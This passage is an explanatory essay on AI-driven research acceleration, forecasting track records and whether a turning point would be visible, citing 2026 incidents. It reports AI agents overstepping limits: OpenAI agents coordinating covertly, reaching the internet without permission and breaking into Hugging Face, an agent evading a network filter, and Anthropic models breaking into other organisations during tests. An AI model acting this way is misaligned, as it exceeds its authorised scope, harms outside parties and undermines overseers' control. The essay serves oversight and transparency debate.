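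Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Another survey, which METR ran among technical workers, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but seem to be strengthening. An average over 16 points could hide a much larger effect from the most recent points.

This is compatible with the estimates of r above 1, which apply to a laboratory where AI does all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues describe one where people still do most of it. If both are right, progress would speed up modestly for some time and then much more as the last human tasks disappeared.

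An acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose training a model takes two equally expensive processes, and AI research makes one of them almost free. The total cost only halves, and the other process then limits further progress. Some software also has little room to improve. Code that already uses chips at 50% of their full speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary spurts because AI is likely to be much better at some parts of the work than at others. The first few months of a spurt might look just like the start of an intelligence explosion to people inside the laboratory.

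### What would change outside

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the bottlenecks outside the laboratory would remain even with recursive self-improvement. But they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it.

They are probably right about a laboratory that speeds up only at what it can easily test, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration. AI systems might rapidly get better at programming, mathematics and making other AI systems more efficient, because a computer can check the results within minutes. They might improve much more slowly at winning appeals, which take weeks to judge. The billing office would then get cheaper software and better programmers, but its AI clerk would still make many of the same mistakes.

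The reply is less convincing if the loop produced a general AI. Krueger argued that a system able to learn from a few corrections could do much of the fitting-in itself. Cunningham and colleagues mention one way the loop could lead to such a system. While improving benchmark scores, a narrow system might discover a method that lets models learn on the job from very few examples, which is roughly the ability Patel says they lack.

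Even then, some delays outside the laboratories, such as long medical trials, would remain. Chan and colleagues accept that generally superhuman systems might not greatly speed up technological progress, because running experiments, setting up supply chains and complying with regulations all take time.

Some harms require fewer steps between design and effect. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each patient. Computer attacks can also happen as fast as software runs. Rapid progress inside a laboratory might therefore change what criminals and armies could do long before it changed hospital billing.

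Faster AI research inside the laboratories would also widen the gap between companies. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are four months behind the best closed ones. If the leading laboratory's progress became ten times as fast and nobody else's did, a four-month lead would soon amount to 40 months of progress at today's speed. Its rivals and its government might have little idea what its models could do, especially if it kept the best ones for internal use.

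The laboratories would still depend on the outside world for money and chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even minor obstacles to deployment would slow revenue growth, and so purchases of computing power. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If better software can't substitute for additional chips, slow adoption could hold back the laboratories too. The effect may be weak for now, because investors pay for much of the companies' spending in the hope of later profits.

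### Slowing down by choice

Companies can also slow the loop themselves, as they did in 2026. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work on separate tests of their hacking skills. Instead, Chan and colleagues write, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident also weakens one argument that internal use would move quickly, because a failed experiment harmed a company outside the laboratory.

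OpenAI afterwards paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September an agent in another OpenAI training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing that involved tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

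These pauses show that a company can stop some of its most valuable work within days, without a law or court order. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop an intelligence explosion. Each pause followed an embarrassing failure, and an acceleration that seemed to be going well might not produce one. The companies also stopped separately and for their own reasons, so none had to rely on a rival's promise.

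Many of the people in charge want a more dependable way to slow down. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has said he hopes the industry will slow down. Anthropic has called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. Clark has published a joint statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

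Eth and Davidson thought people might instead put up barriers whenever progress seemed frightening and take them down when it seemed slow, as governments did with lockdowns during Covid. Progress might then stay roughly steady even if r was well above 1.

Pausing would become harder to manage as the loop sped up. When software efficiency doubles every four and a half months, a laboratory that pauses for two weeks misses about a tenth of a doubling. If efficiency doubled every eight days, a rival that kept working during the pause would end up with software more than three times as efficient.

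## Has AI progress been foreseen, and would a turning point be visible in time?

A company or a government can slow AI research only if it knows that the research has begun to accelerate. Some people expect plenty of warning, because researchers measure progress constantly and companies release their systems one after another. Others expect most people to notice very late, even if many of the signs are public. Past forecasts don't show which group is right, because some predicted faster progress than occurred and others predicted slower.

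### The case for no surprise

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for a gradual transition. The company planned to release successively more powerful systems so that people could try them, learn their faults, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes were still low. For example, a hospital that has used three generations of letter-writing tools will probably be less surprised by the fourth.

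OpenAI cautioned, however, that an AGI that could speed up its own development might bring major changes "surprisingly quickly", and it expected even a transition that started slowly to go fast in its final stages. So it was explaining why a gradual transition would be better, not promising that the whole transition would be gradual.

OpenAI later moved further from the idea of a single breakthrough. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, it now regards its 2019 decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, as "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objects that releasing GPT-2 in stages was already the gradual approach. His objection has some merit, since releasing models gradually must sometimes involve delays.

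Narayanan also expects a warning, and gave Cotra three reasons in April 2025. He thinks progress is continuous by default, and that researchers can make it more continuous by measuring the right things. He also said that without continuity, arguing for intervention starts to resemble demanding costly preparations because aliens might land tomorrow. The third reason explains why a government would want observable evidence before acting, but it doesn't make that evidence more likely to appear.

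Slow deployment would also give people time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long causal chain between a more capable system and its effects on society, with many points where people can step in. If hospitals take ten years to hand over their billing to AI, the later ones can learn from the earlier ones. But the chain is short when a laboratory uses its own models. Cotra worries that companies will apply AI almost entirely to their own research, so that outsiders see little for several years and then a great deal at once.

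### Why there might be no alarm

The best-known argument against relying on a warning is in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. The essay starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Students sitting alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

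Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes that fear because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. It does this even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, since most alarms are false. He argues that no event will do the same for general AI, because critics can always say, often correctly, that an impressive task turned out to be easier than people had thought. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess without general methods.

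Inventors can be badly wrong about how soon their own work will succeed. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky, who cites both cases, adds that people outside the leading project will usually know even less, because the date depends on whoever knows most. He chose these cases because they are striking, so we can't infer from them how often such forecasts fail. He accepts that people also said "decades" when the answer was decades, but argues that the experts would have felt much the same in either case.

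One reader of the essay showed that forecasters could make no mistakes and still give no warning. Suppose someone rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected number of rolls still needed is 20. General AI would be like this if it needed one lucky discovery. If it needed ten, each taking two years on average, the expected wait would also start at 20 years, but would shrink by two years with each discovery. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows how many discoveries remain, so forecasters can't count them off.

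He also doubts that most forecasts rest on any model of progress. At a conference, after a panel of prominent researchers had mostly agreed that general AI was far away, he asked for the least impressive thing that AI definitely couldn't do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was between 50 and 60%, and within months a system had reached 70%. *WinoGrande*, by Sakaguchi and colleagues, reports that models passed 90% in 2019. The two-year forecast therefore probably held, but a three-year one would have failed.

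Another of his examples is a survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Researchers asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a date 44 years away, while those asked when every occupation could be automated gave one 121 years away. Commenters pointed out that the second group had first estimated dates for automating a series of increasingly difficult jobs, and may have pushed the last date back to stay consistent. That makes the researchers look less confused, but a government still couldn't plan around an answer that changes by 77 years depending on how the question is asked.

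Yudkowsky's prediction that people would be embarrassed to call general AI imminent until very near the end has held up less well. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a business conference in New York where seven or eight of about ten panellists raised their hands for AGI by 2030. The moderator had defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. Yet eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years, and when Cotra asked about this, they backed away from the definition. People can now say that AGI is close without embarrassment, partly because many of them use the term for something much less capable.

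### Jumps in earlier technologies

A warning is more likely if capability grows without discontinuities. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it had made a hundred years of progress in five, which counted as a 95-year discontinuity.

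AI Impacts found a jump of at least ten years in 20 of the trends, and one of at least a century in 15. Many of these depended on patchy data. Only ten events produced a jump of a century or more that stood out clearly from the earlier trend, and about a third of the trends contained one. AI Impacts chose trends because they seemed likely to jump, so such jumps should be less common in technology generally. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. For comparison, it assumes that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would make the share 8%.

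Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a sudden advance that most people didn't see coming. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that over roughly a thousand years, the best explosives went from about half as effective as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as effective. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. Most people learned of them from the headlines about Hiroshima, because governments had kept the project secret.

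The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is a better example of how a jump can come out of gradual progress. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for 16 years, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the ocean until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then, planes were about four times as fast as the best liners. The jump would have astonished anyone who followed only ocean crossings, but they could have predicted it by tracking the range of aeroplanes. Grace thinks people could similarly have predicted the arrival of intercontinental missiles in 1957 by comparing trends in rockets and aircraft.

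AI could produce jumps like this in employment. An agent that can do 18 of a job's 20 steps may only help the worker. Once it can do all 20 dependably, it might already be much faster and cheaper than the worker. A forecaster would have to track the agent's progress on each step, because employment figures would change little until late.

The investigation included two trends in AI. Between 1984 and 2018, the ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at the previous rate. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that transformed image recognition, was not such a jump either, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with. Both trends measure narrow skills, but they fit the view, shared by both camps, that capability has mostly grown continuously.

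### Did language models acquire abilities suddenly?

Researchers had a similar argument about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues, collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers, but the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did much better. The paper called an ability emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models. If many abilities are like this, a laboratory could train a larger model and discover only afterwards that it can do something dangerous.

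Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness came largely from the scoring. A test of arithmetic usually gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. The chances of error add up from digit to digit, as they do from step to step in a long task:

| Accuracy per digit | Five-digit answers fully correct |
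|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a steady improvement from 50% to 95% accuracy per digit looks like a leap from failure to competence. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the leaps in arithmetic mostly turned into smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

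Their explanation is convincing for many of these tests, and it means researchers can predict more than the original graphs suggested. But users often need a completely correct answer, as an accountant does with a sum, so a smoothly improving model can still become useful, or dangerous, over a short period. To predict when, researchers must know in advance which ability will matter and find a way to give partial credit for it.

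### Benchmark forecasts

Recent forecasts of AI test scores have tended to be too cautious. In November 2025 the two camps wrote in Asterisk that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system might outscore the best humans on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They thought it might even do so on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out.

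When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%, while people can solve every game in the test. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, the foundation reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's score on 3 September depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from the foundation, reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models. Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, which had features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in view.

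So the benchmark was either saturated a few months before 2027 or still had some way to go. Either result fits what the camps wrote, partly because they said only that saturation was possible, and such a forecast is hard to get wrong. But anyone who extrapolated from the March scores would have predicted much slower progress than occurred.

Progress looks much smoother when many tests are combined. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That is about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's estimate of 14 or 15 for the preceding period. Someone could have predicted the index fairly well while being wrong about every benchmark in it.

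Narayanan and Kapoor think saturated benchmarks are weak evidence of how well AI can do jobs, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* camp agrees there is a gap between scores and usefulness but thinks it is smaller, and treats some tests of research engineering as important evidence. A high score can also be misleading. In February 2026 OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, and found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and that at least 59% of the 138 problems it audited had checks that rejected correct solutions.

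The joint statement may have been too cautious about science as well. Both camps expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, as The Next Web describes in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many came with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI says the others could contain errors, and whether the model worked "independently" depends on how much people guided it. But if even a modest share of the results are new and correct, it will be hard to say that AI can't make discoveries independently.

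### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are probably the most influential trend in AI forecasting. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Since 2019, horizons had doubled about every seven months. At that rate, the best model of February 2026 would have had a horizon of about 3.3 hours, but Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had one of about 12 hours.

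METR also calculated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. Extrapolating at that rate would have given 17 hours, so forecasts from the same series are far too low or somewhat too high, depending on where the trend line starts. Several groups later estimated a doubling time of about four months. A correction in March 2026 also lowered the measured values for recent models by up to 20%.

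The more serious problem is that METR considers measurements above 16 hours, or two working days, unreliable with its current tasks. In May 2026, it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The best-known trend therefore becomes unreliable well before the point at which models could do a month's work unaided. METR can write longer tasks, but skilled people must then spend weeks on each one to measure how long it takes.

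### Forecasts that were too fast

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It concluded that the quantities it had predicted for 2025, such as benchmark scores, had advanced at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of its descriptions of events were on track. The scenario covers about two and three quarter years. At 65% of its pace, the same events would take a little over four years and finish in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027.

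When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its forecasters' median dates for strong AGI were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland and Larsen. By November, Kokotajlo and Larsen had pushed their dates back two years, and Lifland had pushed his back four. In 2026 the group moved some of its dates earlier again. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a hospital that planned around these dates would have had to revise its plans twice in about a year.

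Forecast dates on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, have also moved later. In December 2024, the median forecast for the first general AI system was 2031, according to Benjamin Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025), a review for 80,000 Hours. By July 2026, the median was October 2032. Over those 19 months, models improved faster than the older trends implied. The forecasts may have moved later partly because the question requires a system that can also assemble a complicated model car, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date.

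The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, made up of AI experts, economists and people with outstanding forecasting records, expects a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reports that the experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. The definition is demanding, because the AI must beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

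Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet. On nearer questions, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is only a modest reason to doubt the later date, because the same experts could underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right about how long the last few occupations will take.

### A forecast from 2021

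In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject his later scenario, call the story's predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". In a podcast discussion with one of them, Kokotajlo conceded that his predictions about society were mostly wrong in direction. He had expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into rival political territories.

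One essay is a small sample, and people remember it because it did well. But it fits a pattern in the other forecasts. Kokotajlo could extend measured technical trends, but nobody had a comparable trend for how people would respond. He could therefore describe the chatbots of 2026 fairly well without knowing how they would affect politics. Even a government with perfect forecasts of capability would have difficulty predicting how people would respond.

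### Smooth progress can be fast

Even continuous progress, correctly measured, might not give people much time. For example, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted a "slow takeoff" in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which he defined as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody would build a slightly worse AGI first, and that would already transform the economy.

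Christiano's slow takeoff would still be fast. At about 3% growth a year, world output takes 23 years to double. Doubling in four years would require 19% growth a year, faster than China grew at its peak. AI Impacts compares Christiano's definition with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, in which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff could easily be moderate by Bostrom's definition, so two people who both predict a slow takeoff may disagree by a factor of ten or more about how long it will last.

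The economic statistics might also reveal it late. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains this by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose AI starts at 0.1% of world output, which is roughly what the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic now amounts to. If the AI part triples every year and the rest grows by 3%, total output develops like this:

| Year | AI part (world output at the start is about 100) | Growth of total output that year |
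|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 24 | 16% |
| 6 | 73 | 37% |
| 7 | 219 | 78% |
| 8 | 656 | 129% |

Output first completes a four-year doubling early in the seventh year, and the first one-year doubling starts about two months later, so the example only just meets Christiano's definition of slow takeoff. An economist looking only at total growth would see nothing very unusual until the fourth year, although the AI part had grown at the same rate from the start. Bottlenecks like those Jones and Tonetti describe could stop the tripling long before the eighth year. The example shows only that slow takeoff, under Christiano's definition, doesn't guarantee years of obvious warning in the growth figures.

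*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes the same distinction using Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but steep. It describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Much more capable AI follows within another year. A government could pass a law in three years, but a clerk would hardly have time to train for a new career that would still exist when she finished.

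Yudkowsky rejects Christiano's picture altogether. He expects the economy to keep growing at around 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds, without ever passing through the intermediate stages. Events since 2018 have mostly fit Christiano's picture, since companies have sold a long series of weaker systems before anyone has built a general one. This is some evidence that the series will continue, but we can't infer from it how large the last step will be, especially if a company takes that step without selling anything.

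### Who would see a turning point first?

Staff at the laboratories would probably be the first to notice that research had sped up. Cotra considers a real increase in their rate of discovery the clearest signal, though a late one. In *AI 2027*, the leading company keeps its best models for itself and sells products only slightly better than its rivals', so its customers cannot tell how far ahead it is.

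The public could not use several of the strongest models of 2026. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. It shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. People learned of that decision from the Wall Street Journal, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model that wrote the mathematics manuscripts also remains unreleased.

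Companies have good reasons to hold back a dangerous model, and none of these models was a complete secret. But OpenAI's 2023 argument depended on people experiencing each generation themselves before the next one arrived. When a company withholds a model, outsiders have to rely on what it chooses to publish. The better a model is at causing harm, the stronger the reason to restrict it, so step-by-step release may give people the least experience of the abilities they most need to prepare for.

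Governments see a little more. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release, with some of the model's safeguards switched off. It reported its findings on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began the rollout (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*). Officials may have known the findings earlier, which would have helped them prepare, but would not have helped companies that might have wanted to improve their defences before the rollout.

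Even AI laboratories can be slow to see what their own systems are doing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began.

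Other delays ranged from days to months. By 25 September, OpenAI had reported on the agent that got past a network filter on the 20th. At about the same time, it disclosed that agents had probed American government websites during the summer, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. Some of these delays may reflect careful investigation, since a company that announces every suspicion will make mistakes.

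Such delays would matter much more if research sped up. Accelerating research would also be harder to detect from outside than a break-in. Hugging Face noticed the attack and had strong reason to report it, but if a laboratory's research suddenly became ten times as fast, there would be no victim to report the change.

### What companies could report

The two camps agree more about transparency than about almost anything else. In a joint statement, they call for independent audits of systems during and after training, better protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbours for outside researchers, and laws that make developers disclose their safety measures. Both camps think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and possibly catastrophic, although only one expects an intelligence explosion at all.

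Cotra wants AI companies to publish their best internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. Companies usually publish scores when they release a model, so an unreleased model can go unnoticed. She would also like to know what share of a company's code changes are both written and reviewed by AI, because research can accelerate greatly only if people stop checking most of it. She wants companies to report serious incidents too, such as a model that lied about something important and covered up the records.

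Narayanan supports measures like these. Cotra asked him to imagine seeing inside the companies and finding AI systems that led teams, handled purchasing and moved significant amounts of money. He said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. He added that such reporting would help make progress continuous for outsiders, who now learn of these changes only when a product appears.

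Companies have reasons to resist disclosure. Competitors learn whom to copy from a high rate of discovery, a low rate worries investors, and an account of a model's lies is embarrassing. Cotra suggests that a third party could combine the figures and publish an average, but there are so few leading companies that people might guess which was which. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, raised the possibility of confidential reports to a government agency. Cotra would prefer that to nothing, but doubts that ten or fifty officials could interpret the figures quickly and then persuade anyone to listen.

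She wants the figures to be public for much the same reason Yudkowsky wants an alarm. Rumours that inform people at San Francisco parties aren't enough to justify costly action in Washington or Brussels. She thinks it would be powerful if a well-known sceptic such as Narayanan examined the data and announced that he had changed his mind. That might be as close to a fire alarm as anything can get, since everyone would know that everyone else had heard it.

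Narayanan and Kapoor plan to expand their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They stress that it would measure the present instead of predicting the future, and that reaching a capability threshold would be necessary but not always sufficient for a large impact. It could test only the models that companies make available, so it would need something like Cotra's reporting to cover the rest.

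A warning also works better when people have decided beforehand what to do about it. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay noted that we leave the building when a fire alarm sounds partly because we have practised since childhood. Governments could likewise agree in advance that a certain result, such as a sustained doubling in the pace of research, would trigger an inspection or a pause. That agreement would settle whether the result called for a response, though they would still argue about the result itself.

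Lawmakers have adopted a small part of this. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both focus on transparency, and SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Both deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so neither would have shortened the nine days that OpenAI took to recognise its own agents.
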